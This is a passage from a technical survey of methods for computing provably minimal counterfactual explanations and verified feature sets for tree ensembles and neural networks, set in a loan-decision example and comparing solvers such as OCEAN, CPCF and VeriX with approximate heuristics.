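Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, find exact counterfactuals with an integer program called OCEAN. Earlier integer programs for forests needed a 0-or-1 variable for every leaf of every tree and for every interval of every feature. OCEAN mostly needs one for every level of every tree, which records whether the counterfactual goes left or right at that level. An input passes through only five splits on its way down a tree of depth 5, so five variables are enough to identify one of 32 leaves. For 100 trees that makes 500 variables, compared with up to 3,200 if each leaf had its own.

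The program also has to keep the paths through different trees consistent. Otherwise the solver could count tree C's vote, which requires an income above 6, while sending the same applicant down the low-income side of tree A. OCEAN prevents this with continuous variables that record how far each feature has moved past each threshold. The resulting program is much smaller than earlier ones. For a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 on the Adult census data, OCEAN's constraints had 18,330 non-zero terms, against 163,605 in the earlier formulation. Parmentier and Vidal also prove that OCEAN's relaxation is at least as tight as the older one, which helps branch and bound discard more cases.

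They tested OCEAN on eight datasets, with 20 people from each. It took between 0.5 and 3 seconds per person on average. MACE, the SMT-based method, took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the datasets and ran past a 900-second limit on the other four. On the Credit data, MACE's counterfactuals were also about 20 per cent further away in total than OCEAN's, although both methods are exact. This is probably because MACE's tolerance was 0.001 in this test and many of the true minimum distances on Credit are tiny.

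Alesya Raevskaya and Tuomo Lehtonen took a different approach in 2025, using *maximum satisfiability*, or MaxSAT. A MaxSAT problem consists entirely of true-or-false statements. Some are hard, meaning that they must hold, and others are soft, meaning that the solver may break them at a price. It looks for the solution with the lowest total price. As Khouna and colleagues describe the encoding, the hard statements make sure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, that the leaves fit together and that the desired class wins the vote. The soft statements say that each feature stays on its present side of each threshold. For the applicant they are:

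- Income stays at or below 4 (price 1).
- Income stays at or below 6 (price 2).
- Savings stay at or below 3 (price 1).

The weights are the distances from her present position to the first threshold and from there to the next. Moving to box 1 breaks the first and third statements, whose weights total 2, and moving to box 2 breaks the first and second, whose weights total 3. The total weight of the broken statements is always the L1 distance, so the solution with the lowest total is the nearest counterfactual.

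This works best with *hard voting*, where each tree casts one whole vote, because "at least two of these three trees" is nearly a logical statement. In *soft voting*, each leaf gives every class a score, such as 0.73 for approval, and the forest adds up the scores. Boosted ensembles and scikit-learn's random forests work this way. Khouna and colleagues extended the MaxSAT method to soft voting, but translating sums of decimals into true-or-false statements makes the problem much larger. ocean-py's *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* documents a public implementation that handles both kinds of voting in random forests.

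Khouna and colleagues' own method, CPCF, uses *constraint programming*. Each variable starts with a finite list of possible values, and the solver repeatedly deletes values that can't be part of any solution. CPCF represents each numerical feature with one variable, the number of the interval that contains the feature's value. A table lists the cost of moving to each interval. The applicant's three income intervals cost 0, 1 and 3, and her two savings intervals cost 0 and 1.

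Suppose the solver has found box 1 and now looks for a counterfactual with a cost below 2. It deletes the top income interval, which has a cost of 3. Without an income above 6, tree C must vote to refuse, so trees A and B must both vote to approve. Tree A then requires the middle income interval and tree B requires the higher savings interval, each at a cost of 1. The total is 2, so no counterfactual has a cost below 2.

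The cost tables also make it easy to change the distance. To switch from L1 to L2, CPCF only has to square the costs, which become 0, 1 and 9 for the income intervals. OCEAN's integer program becomes quadratic under L2, which slows it down, especially on datasets with many numerical features.

### Which solver is fastest

In May 2026, Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, OCEAN, MaxSAT and MACE on ten datasets. They used hard-voting random forests, soft-voting random forests and XGBoost, a boosted ensemble that MACE doesn't support. The standard model had 100 trees of depth 5. For each dataset, they trained five versions of each model and explained 50 decisions by each version, for a total of 2,500 queries per type of ensemble. Each query had a time limit of 900 seconds.

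CPCF and OCEAN each found and proved the minimum for more than 99 per cent of the queries in all three groups. On soft-voting forests, CPCF's median time per query ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the ten datasets, and OCEAN's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. The table gives the medians in seconds for five of the datasets, with and without a plausibility constraint, which keeps counterfactuals within the region where real data lie.

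| Dataset | Features | CPCF | OCEAN | CPCF, plausible | OCEAN, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 48.4 |
| Students | 30 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 25.8 |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 78.5 |
| Online News | 47 | 6.3 | 41.9 | 21.6 | 132.5 |
| Spambase | 57 | 11.6 | 61.9 | 43.4 | 106.7 |

OCEAN looks much slower here than in 2021, when it averaged 2.7 seconds on Spambase. This is partly because Khouna and colleagues count the time taken to build the optimisation problem as well as to solve it, whereas earlier comparisons usually counted only the solving. Without building time, CPCF and OCEAN are about equally fast on soft-voting forests. CPCF's lead in the table therefore matters most to someone who needs a single explanation. A bank that explains thousands of decisions by the same forest might build the problem once and reuse it, and would then have less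 reason to prefer CPCF.

MaxSAT was the fastest method on hard-voting forests but became inefficient when the trees had decimal scores. CPCF was the best on soft-voting forests and XGBoost, and its running time grew more slowly than OCEAN's as the number or depth of trees increased. The experiments covered forests of up to 500 trees and depths of up to 8. To summarise which solver to choose, the study compared them in 1,690 settings twice, once by total time and once by solving time alone. MACE won one of these 3,380 comparisons. OCEAN did well on soft-voting forests with a moderate number of thresholds per feature, mainly when only solving time counted.

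Thibaut Vidal co-authored OCEAN, CPCF and counterfactual maps, so this test isn't independent. It does include an outside method, MaxSAT, and report where MaxSAT performs better.

The proofs also depend on small numerical choices. CPCF works with whole numbers, so it multiplies each tree's score by a billion and rounds it. Both CPCF and OCEAN require the desired class to win by at least 0.0000001, so an input for which it wins by less doesn't count as a counterfactual. These choices hardly matter for a loan decision, but the certificate applies to the problem with them included.

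The plausibility constraint uses a second forest, an *isolation forest*, whose trees split the data at random until each point is alone. An unusual point tends to need far fewer splits than a typical one. The constraint therefore requires the counterfactual's average path through these trees to have at least a minimum length. In this test, the minimum was set so that 10 per cent of the training data would count as outliers.

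An isolation forest also consists of trees, so it too is constant on boxes. The solver can treat it as more trees with more thresholds, and the counterfactual it returns is proved to be the nearest plausible one. Without the isolation forest constraint, many of the certified minima fail the plausibility test. Adding the constraint made CPCF 2.4 to 11 times slower, depending on the dataset, and OCEAN 1.7 to 5.3 times slower. Parmentier and Vidal had found in 2021 that it roughly doubled OCEAN's time. Even with the constraint, CPCF's median time never exceeded 44 seconds.

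### Stopping before the proof is complete

Even 44 seconds may be too long for an applicant waiting at a bank counter. CPCF and OCEAN can stop early and still give a guarantee, because throughout the search they keep the best counterfactual found so far and a proven lower bound on the minimum distance.

Suppose that when time runs out, the solver has found only box 2, at distance 3, and has proved that nothing lies nearer than 1.5. The optimality gap is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The bank can give the applicant the advice for box 2 and add that no valid change is less than half as large. It can say this without knowing that the minimum is actually 2.

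Khouna and colleagues measured how quickly the best counterfactual improved during the search. CPCF got close to the minimum sooner than OCEAN on all three types of ensemble, and the difference was largest for random forests. These measurements compare each early answer with the true minimum, which the researchers knew only after the search had finished. The measurements don't cover how fast the lower bounds rose, so we can't tell from them how soon a user could have proved that an early answer was close to the minimum.

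### Counterfactual maps

OCEAN, MaxSAT and CPCF solve a new problem for each applicant, even though the forest and its boxes are the same for everyone. *Counterfactual Maps*, from February 2026, does most of the work in a preprocessing step that runs once per model. After that, each explanation takes milliseconds.

Preprocessing begins by turning the forest into one large decision tree that gives the same output for every input, using a method from Vidal and Schiffer (2020). Each leaf of the new tree is a labeled box that can cover a huge number of the small boxes that the thresholds create. In the loan example, boxes 2 and 3 could merge into one box, "income above 6", because savings make no difference there. A slower version of the method finds the smallest possible number of boxes. *Counterfactual Maps* uses a faster version that may leave some boxes unmerged, which makes later searches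 slightly slower but doesn't change the distance they find.

The second step sorts the boxes for each class into a *KD-tree*, a hierarchy made by splitting the boxes into two groups, then splitting each group again, and so on. For every group, the tree stores a *bounding box*, the smallest box that contains the whole group. The distance from the applicant to a bounding box is easy to compute and is a lower bound on her distance to every box inside.

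With the three approval boxes left unmerged, a search for the applicant could go like this:

1. The bounding box of the whole set is "income above 4, any savings". It lies at distance 1, so no counterfactual can be closer than 1.
2. The set splits into two groups. One contains only box 1, at distance 2. The other contains boxes 2 and 3, and its bounding box, "income above 6, any savings", lies at distance 3.
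3. The search opens the group with the smaller bound and measures the distance to box 1, which is 2.
4. The smallest bound still waiting is 3. Since 3 is more than 2, the search stops and returns the projection onto box 1.

The search can safely stop without measuring the distance to box 2 or box 3 because it always takes the waiting group with the smallest bound. If that bound is no smaller than the best distance found, neither is any other, so no waiting group can contain a closer box. The search may also have discarded groups earlier because their bounds were no smaller than the best distance at that time. The best distance can only fall, so those groups can't contain a closer box either. The list of bounds on everything the search skipped is therefore the certificate that no closer box exists.

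In larger cases, a search can skip nearly all the nodes. For a forest trained on the Breast Cancer dataset, the KD-trees had about 2.5 million nodes on average, and a search visited about 2,700 of them. The bank can also change the distance for each applicant without repeating the preprocessing, for example by adding a prohibitive penalty for changes to a feature that the applicant can't alter.

The same dataset, which describes breast tumour cells with nine scores from 1 to 10, contains an example of a tie. For one sample that the forest classified as benign, OCEAN and the map returned different nearest counterfactuals that the forest would classify as malignant, both at L1 distance 8. OCEAN changed five scores and the map changed four. Both are correct, since each method picks one minimum arbitrarily. A KD-tree search could list one counterfactual for every tied box by continuing until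 the smallest waiting bound exceeds the best distance, instead of stopping when they are equal.

*Counterfactual Maps* compares the method with OCEAN on five datasets, again with 100 trees of depth 5. The times below are in seconds.

| Dataset | KD-tree nodes | Map: preprocessing | Map: 1,000 queries | OCEAN: 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 280 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 619 |
| FICO (credit) | 4,790 | 0.9 | 17.6 | 1,273 |
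| Seeds | 1.6 million | 120 | 8.5 | 5,069 |
| Breast Cancer | 2.5 million | 557 | 45.2 | 1,143 |
| Pima Diabetes | 4.5 million | 468 | 32.1 | 42,983 |

The number of queries needed to make up for the preprocessing time depends on the dataset. On Pima Diabetes, OCEAN takes about 43 seconds per query, so a map is quicker overall after 11 queries. On Breast Cancer, OCEAN takes only about 1.1 seconds per query, so a map is quicker overall only after roughly 500. A bank that retrains its forest has to build the map again.

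The number of boxes limits this method. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, and it also depends heavily on the type of feature. Pima Diabetes has only 8 features, but they are all numerical, with many possible thresholds, and its KD-trees take up 3.2 gigabytes. COMPAS has 13 features after encoding, all yes-or-no, and its KD-trees take up 0.025 megabytes. None of the five datasets has more than 23 features, so the results don't show whether this method could handle Spambase, which has 57 numerical features and on which CPCF took about 12 seconds per query.

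*Counterfactual Maps* identifies extracting the boxes as the main bottleneck. Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025), in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, report converting forests into equivalent single trees more than ten times as fast as earlier methods of this kind. The resulting trees are about as large as those from earlier methods, so faster conversion could save time but would still leave millions of boxes to store. To get around this problem, *Counterfactual Maps* suggests approximating the boxes in a way that still gives provable bounds, or answering most queries from a map and sending the few difficult ones to a solver.

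## Guaranteeing which features must change, not how far

The certificates described so far depend on a distance, so rescaling the features can change which counterfactual is nearest. Some researchers avoid this problem by proving which features must change, but not how far. They include Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva, who work with logic solvers, and Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and Clark Barrett, who work with neural network verifiers.

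These methods usually guarantee only a weaker kind of minimality, too. Finding the smallest set of features is often infeasible for a neural network, but proving that a set contains no unnecessary features is much easier. This weaker guarantee is enough to prevent the mistake in Freiesleben's example, where an applicant sees gender among the things she apparently had to change. It rules out including gender if changing the other features in the set is enough to change the decision.

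### Contrastive sets and sufficient sets

Suppose the bank now asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant has a guarantor (A), a permanent job (B) and collateral (C). It approves the loan if A is true, or if B and C are both true. All three are false for our applicant, so the bank refuses.

A *contrastive set* is a set of features that can change the decision when only those features vary. {A} is contrastive because a guarantor would get her the loan, and {B, C} is contrastive because a permanent job and collateral together would too. A *sufficient set* is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. {A, B} is sufficient for the refusal because, with neither a guarantor nor a permanent job, she won't get the loan even if she has collateral.

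Formally, for a classifier f and an input v:

- A set Y is contrastive if some input x has xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).
- A set X is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X.

A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not contrastive, so a verifier can test both properties with one query. It holds some features fixed, lets the rest vary and searches for a different decision. The free features are contrastive if it finds one, and the fixed features are sufficient if it proves that none exists.

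The set {A, B, C} is also contrastive, but it is larger than necessary. A set is *subset-minimal* if removing any of its members destroys the property in question. The subset-minimal contrastive sets here are {A} and {B, C}, and the subset-minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A stricter condition is that a set be *cardinality-minimal*, which means that no other set with the property has fewer members. Both of those sufficient sets are cardinality-minimal, but {A} is the only cardinality-minimal contrastive set.

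Each of these two lists determines the other. A *hitting set* for a list of sets contains at least one member of each. The irreducible hitting sets for {A} and {B, C} are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are the sufficient sets. The irreducible hitting sets for {A, B} and {A, C} are {A} and {B, C}, which are the contrastive sets. This always works because if the features we hold fixed miss a contrastive set entirely, all of its members are free, so the decision can change and the fixed features aren't sufficient. If the fixed features hit every contrastive set, the free ones can't contain a contrastive set, so the decision can't change.

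Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva proved this duality in 2020. Izza and Marques-Silva point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that it builds on Reiter's older work on diagnosing faults in systems. The duality is useful to an auditor because it implies that a feature missing from every subset-minimal contrastive set is also missing from every subset-minimal sufficient set. If the bank also recorded gender and ignored it, gender would be missing from both lists.

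Izza and Marques-Silva also prove a link between contrastive sets and adversarial examples. If k features form a contrastive set, then some input that differs from the original in at most k features gets a different decision. Conversely, the features that differ in any such input form a contrastive set. A cardinality-minimal contrastive set is therefore the set of features that change in a nearest counterfactual under L0. The SMT-based method MACE already finds such sets when it runs under L0, if the model is small enough for it to finish.

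Like an L0 minimum, a contrastive set does not specify how large the applicant's changes must be. When a verifier confirms that a set is contrastive, it returns an input that receives a different decision, but that input is not guaranteed to be close to hers.

### Removing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a subset-minimal set is *greedy deletion*. To find a contrastive set, the algorithm starts with every feature free to change and goes through them one at a time, in some order. It fixes each feature at its present value and uses the verifier to check whether the decision can still change. If it can, the feature stays fixed. If not, the algorithm frees the feature again and includes it in the contrastive set.

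On the loan rule, trying A first, this goes as follows:

1. Fix A. The decision can still change through B and C together, so A stays fixed.
2. Fix B as well. Only C is free, and collateral alone doesn't get her the loan, so B belongs to the set.
3. Fix C instead. Only B is free, and a job alone isn't enough either, so C belongs to the set.

The result is {B, C}. It is subset-minimal because neither feature can be removed, but the applicant would have to find both a job and collateral when a guarantor would have been enough. Trying to delete B first gives {A}. In greedy deletion, an early choice can rule out the best answer, as it can in a distance search that stops at a local minimum.

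One pass is enough because freeing more features can never make it harder to change the decision. At step 2, the decision couldn't change with only C free. Any later test without B would have the same features free or fewer, so the decision still couldn't change, and B doesn't need to be retested. The method therefore needs about one query per feature, or 784 for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. The same image has about 10²³⁶ sets of pixels, too many to find the smallest set by testing them all.

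Hitting sets offer a better way. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes an algorithm that searches for the smallest contrastive set by collecting sufficient ones. Suppose it has found that {A, B} is sufficient. Every contrastive set must then contain A or B, so it proposes a smallest set that does, for example {B}. The verifier finds that changing only B, the job, can't change the decision, so {A, C} is sufficient too. The smallest set that hits both {A, B} and {A, C} is {A}. Changing A can change the decision, so the search ends.

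Each proposal is as small as the known sufficient sets allow, so the smallest contrastive set can't be smaller than it. This bound holds even if the search stops early. But the number of sufficient sets the search has to collect can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each one takes further calls to the verifier. Izza and Marques-Silva report no test of this algorithm on neural networks. In their experiments, they look only for subset-minimal sets.

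### Measuring the distance to the smallest set

An intermediate option is to accept a subset-minimal set and prove how much larger it could be than the smallest set. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) does this for sufficient sets by running two searches in parallel.

The first search, greedy deletion, starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. The number still fixed is an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set. The second search looks for very small contrastive sets. It checks single features first, which is quick because all the others stay fixed, and then pairs. By duality, every sufficient set must contain each feature that is contrastive on its own and at least one member of each contrastive pair.

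For the loan, A is contrastive alone and {B, C} is a contrastive pair, so every sufficient set has at least two members. Greedy deletion finds {A, B} or {A, C}, which matches this lower bound, so the answer is cardinality-minimal. If the upper bound were 7 and the lower bound 5, the set found would be at most 7/5 times the smallest size. This ratio serves the same purpose for sets as the optimality gap does for distances.

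Bassan and Katz tried the method on two networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other classified clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format. They used the 100 images in each dataset that the network was least confident about, because these tend to need the largest explanations, and allowed an hour per image. The average ratio was 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for clothing, so the digit sets were on average no more than about 60 per cent larger than necessary. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from oversized sets and how much from a weak lower bound, which rises slowly once the search reaches pairs because a digit image has up to 306,936 of them.

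They also compared their greedy search, which uses information from the small contrastive sets, with the 2019 method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva. The code for that method wasn't available, so they reimplemented it on the same verifier. Within the one-hour limit, their own search settled the status of 40.4 per cent more pixels and returned sets 9.7 per cent smaller.

Many searches still ran out of time on a network with only 40 hidden units. To speed them up, Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels into patches and freed or fixed each patch as a whole. Every search then finished within the hour, and they found the resulting pictures easier to understand. However, the explanations contained many more pixels, because a whole patch stays in even if only one of its pixels matters.

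### Sets that hold within a radius

In these definitions, a free pixel may take any value. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, object that this includes inputs no one would meet in practice and can make sufficient sets unnecessarily large. Like several other groups, they let the free features vary only within a stated distance of the original input, which makes the sets *distance-restricted*.

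For example, under the original linear rule, the bank approves if 2 × income + savings is at least 10, and the applicant has income 3 and savings 2. Suppose each free feature can change by at most r (an L-infinity radius of r).

| Radius r | Subset-minimal contrastive sets | Subset-minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.667 | none | the empty set |
| From 0.667 to below 1 | {income, savings} | {income}, {savings} |
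| From 1 to below 2 | {income} | {income} |
| 2 or more | {income}, {savings} | {income, savings} |

At a radius of 0.8, only moving both features can change the decision. At a radius of 1, moving income alone is enough. Below 0.667, the L-infinity minimum for this applicant, the refusal stands even when no feature is held fixed, so the empty set is sufficient. The duality holds in every row.

Restricting the radius makes verification easier, just as a small search region helps an integer program. But it brings back the distance that sets were supposed to avoid, along with its units. A sufficient set guarantees the decision only for changes within the radius. At a radius of 1, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her income alone fixes the refusal, although saving 2 more would get her the loan. A contrastive set remains contrastive at a larger radius, since the input that changes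 the decision is still available, but it may stop being minimal. For example, {income, savings} is subset-minimal at a radius of 0.8 but has an unnecessary member at 1.

Someone therefore has to choose the radius, and the explanation depends heavily on it. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that with a radius of 1 per cent of the brightness range, the network's answer could not change, so the explanation was empty. Small radii make sufficient sets look impressively short. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the radius at which it first matters, which at least lets the user see the effect of the choice.

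### VeriX and its successors

VeriX, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs greedy deletion for sufficient sets with a verifier limited to 300 seconds per query. It starts with the pixels that seem to affect the network's confidence least, in the hope of freeing many of them. To show that a pixel must stay fixed, the verifier produces an image that gets a different answer from the network, in which that pixel and some of the free ones have changed. The user therefore receives one counterfactual for every pixel in the explanation without extra computation, though none is guaranteed to be the nearest.

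For MNIST digits at a radius of 5 per cent, the average set had 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. Trying the pixels in random order raised the average to 294 pixels. For traffic signs at a radius of 0.5 per cent, the average set had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. In the digit images, many of the essential pixels lay in the black background. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network relying on the absence of strokes as well as their presence, so that it classifies a digit as a 1 partly because the strokes that would make it look like an 8 are missing. That explanation goes a little beyond the certificate, which covers brightness changes of up to 5 per cent but not a change from black to white.

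Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular heuristic that picks out segments of an image and estimates by sampling whether they determine the answer. Anchors took only 13 seconds per digit, but its explanations were much larger, at 495 pixels. When the researchers kept the chosen segments and replaced the rest with parts of 1,000 other images, the network gave the same answer every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. This is good evidence that explanations from Anchors can be wrong, but poor evidence that VeriX does better on the same test, because swapping the background changes an image far more than the 5 per cent covered by VeriX's guarantee.

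VeriX+, a follow-up system described by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, finds smaller sets in less time. The sets are smaller because it tests pixels in a better order. For each pixel, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the predicted class while that pixel varies within the radius, and it tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. It saves time by testing pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary together, one query settles them all. If it can't, VeriX+ splits the batch in half. Batching changes the number of queries but not the answer. The table gives averages for four of the paper's networks, with times in seconds.

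| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The traffic sign results show that subset-minimality guarantees little about size. Both systems aim for sets from which no pixel can be removed, yet the old order produced sets 60 per cent larger than the new order did. Nobody knows how much smaller the smallest possible sets are.

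The number of pixels in an explanation can be informative even without knowing which pixels they are. For the fully connected digit network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence could tell right answers from wrong ones 82 per cent of the time. Adversarial training also led to smaller explanations, averaging 128 pixels for correct answers.

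All of these systems look for sufficient sets. The 2024 work by Izza and Marques-Silva is the closest to counterfactuals, because it looks for contrastive ones. Their program, SwiftCXp, also tests groups of pixels together and sends up to 30 queries to the verifier at once. With a limit of four hours per image, it found a contrastive set for every image tested. A version that sent one query at a time failed on 20 to 35 per cent of images for two digit networks and on every image for the three other networks. The gain came mostly from finishing more searches. On the smallest digit network, the one-at-a-time version took 75 seconds on the images it finished, and SwiftCXp took 91.

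The contrastive sets are hard to use because they can be large. On a convolutional digit network, where each pixel could move by 0.15 of the brightness range, the average set had 572 pixels, or 73 per cent of the image. The small radius is part of the reason, since small changes to a few pixels rarely alter the network's answer. In the loan table, too, the largest contrastive set occurs at the smallest radius that allows one. A guarantee that no pixel in a set of 572 is superfluous doesn't help much if a very different set of 50 would also work, and the experiment can't rule that out.

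One response is to list many contrastive sets instead of relying on one. Izza and Marques-Silva computed 100 per image for two networks and scored each pixel by the share of sets that contained it. This took about 4 minutes per image for traffic signs and 2 hours for digits. A full list would also show whether a sensitive feature such as gender appears in any explanation, but 100 sets may be only a tiny part of that list.

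### When the verifier runs out of time

Greedy deletion proves subset-minimality only if the verifier answers every query. When a query times out, VeriX keeps the pixel, so the set is still sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. A faster verifier that doesn't search exhaustively also leaves queries unanswered, which increased the average digit explanation from 181 pixels to 331.

On large networks, timeouts can determine which features end up in the explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, say that existing methods had found subset-minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They ran the standard approach on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and allowed 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image, the verifier had found no input with a different answer, and every pixel in the explanation was there because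 a query had timed out.

Their solution is a *verifier-optimal* explanation, which sorts the features into three groups. The verifier has proved that the features in the first group can vary together without changing the answer. For each feature in the second, it has found an input with a different answer. The third contains the features it couldn't decide about. In later queries, these undecided features may vary as well, which gives the verifier more inputs in which to find a different answer.

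With this change and FaVeX, an algorithm that reuses work from earlier queries, De Palma and colleagues did find different answers on the large networks. In one digit, the pixels in the second group covered a small area and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit. The second and third groups together still form a sufficient set within the radius.

The second group offers weaker evidence than it seems to. In an ordinary subset-minimal set, each feature is included because the answer can change when that feature is allowed to vary along with the free ones, but not when it is held fixed. Here, the verifier hasn't proved that the answer stays the same when the feature is fixed, because it never determined whether varying the undecided features alone can change the answer. The different answer might not depend on the highlighted pixel at all. The groups also depend on the time limit,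 so a faster computer could give a different explanation of the same decision by the same network.

### Models where the smallest set is within reach

Another possibility is to choose a model for which the smallest set is easy to find. In a *neural additive model*, each feature goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. The effect of changing income therefore doesn't depend on savings. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this independence to find cardinality-minimal sufficient sets.

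Suppose such a model approves an applicant with 6.5 points to spare. Within the chosen radius, changing her income could lower her score by at most 6 points, savings by 3, age by 2 and the number of credit cards by 1. A set of fixed features is sufficient if the possible losses from the other features total at most 6.5 points. Freeing the least harmful features first gives a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so {income} is sufficient alone. If greedy deletion happens to free income first, it uses up 6 of the 6.5 points and must fix the other three features. Both sets are subset-minimal, but the second is three times as large.

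The method first uses a verifier to bound the largest loss from each feature, narrowly enough to sort the features. These queries take fairly little compute because each concerns a small network with one input, and they can run in parallel. The method then uses binary search on the sorted list to find where the set stops being sufficient, so the number of queries to the whole model grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The result is the smallest possible set because replacing a fixed feature with a more harmful one can never make the set insufficient.

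Bassan and colleagues compared this with greedy deletion on three datasets, trying the features either in a fixed order or from least to most sensitive. The table gives the average number of features in a set and, in brackets, the average time in seconds.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36) | 16.6 (635) | 16.3 (637) |
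| Credit | 3.8 (133) | 12.4 (474) | 3.8 (408) |
| FICO HELOC (credit) | 5.6 (318) | 15.6 (146) | 9.5 (250) |

For the image networks, researchers could at best prove bounds on how much larger greedy deletion's sets were than the smallest set. Here they can measure the gap exactly, and it varies a lot between datasets. With features ordered by sensitivity, greedy deletion almost reached the minimum on Credit, but its sets were four times too large on Breast Cancer. The exact method was also much faster on those two datasets. On FICO HELOC, it was the slowest of the three methods because sorting the features took longer than greedy deletion.

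People usually interpret additive models by plotting the output of each small network at many points. To test whether such sampling is enough, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took only 5 to 7 seconds and produced even smaller sets, but the verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of them as sufficient on Credit and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC. The samples had missed narrow dips in the outputs.

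Sorting would also help with contrastive sets, although these experiments cover only sufficient ones. The guarantor rule is additive if the bank gives 2 points for a guarantor and 1 each for a permanent job and collateral, and approves at 2 points. Taking the largest gains first then gives {A}, which greedy deletion missed. But many rules don't fit a points system. If the bank approved applicants who had both A and B, or both C and D, scoring the four features separately could not reproduce its decisions, and the shortcut would not apply.

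## The case for approximate search, and how far its answers fall short

Every method so far that proves a minimum needs the model's weights or thresholds. A bank that buys credit scores from another company doesn't have access to these. It can only send in an applicant's details and read the score that comes back, so it can't translate the model into a formula for a solver. A bank that owns its model may still find the search too slow. The SMT-based method MACE took more than 12 hours per explanation for a network with 20 hidden units. Heuristic methods need much less time. Some use the model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each feature changes, and others use only its outputs.

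A good counterfactual also depends on more than distance. An applicant who can't earn more may prefer three different suggestions to one that is provably nearest. She may also prefer a larger change that real applicants have made to a smaller one that produces an odd combination of features. Heuristics and solvers can both search for variety or realism directly. Parmentier and Vidal suggest solving the same problem repeatedly, excluding the answers already found, and the search in *Counterfactual Maps* could list every box of approved inputs within a chosen tolerance of the minimum distance. The better reasons for using a heuristic are therefore access, model size and speed.

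### Following the slope

The best-known heuristic, by Wachter and colleagues, minimises the distance plus a penalty for missing the target output, usually by gradient descent. A program calculates how the total would change if each feature moved slightly, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the total fastest, and repeats. Each step takes only about as long as a few runs of the model, so the method can handle networks far too large for a solver.

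DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2016), takes larger steps. It treats the model as linear around the current input and uses the dual-norm formula to jump to the nearest point where the linear version's answer would change. If the real model's answer hasn't changed there, it repeats the process from that point. The bank's original loan rule is linear, so the first jump would land on the exact minimum.

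Neither method works on a forest. A forest's output is constant on each box, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. EMAP, by Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the gradients of a network that imitates the forest. Training the network takes only a record of the forest's outputs. At first, they followed the gradients directly, but the results were unstable when they retrained the network, because there were several local minima.

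Adding EMAP's second network made the results much more stable. This network learns to produce the shifts from the same data with every label reversed and a penalty on long shifts. Two training runs on handwritten digits gave shifts with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

On a synthetic dataset with two features, EMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then produced 2,000 explanations in 0.013 seconds. LIME, which fits a small linear model around each input, took 214 seconds. But LIME doesn't search for counterfactuals, so this comparison doesn't show whether EMAP is faster than other methods that do.

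*FIMAP*, a 2021 version of the same method by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, argues that the direction of the smallest shift also shows how much each feature mattered. For a linear model such as the loan rule, the shortest straight-line route to the boundary is parallel to the weights. The same is approximately true of a curved boundary that is nearly straight close to the applicant. On the synthetic data, EMAP's shifts agreed closely with LIME's weights (average cosine similarity 0.936). This supports using EMAP to find a direction, but gives little evidence about whether the shifts have the right length.

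An example from EMAP's test on census records shows the risk of reading too much into a heuristic's answer. The model predicts that an Asian woman of 33, with 9 years of education and a 35-hour week, earns no more than $50,000. EMAP's "minimal" change raises her age to 46, her education to 14 years and her working week to 43 hours. It also changes her marital status and occupation, her race to white and her sex to male. EMAP found one combination of changes, and more education alone might have been enough. The example therefore doesn't support Chapman-Rounds and colleagues' conclusion that the model requires substantial changes to almost every feature before it will change its decision.

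### Sampling, single trees and live regions

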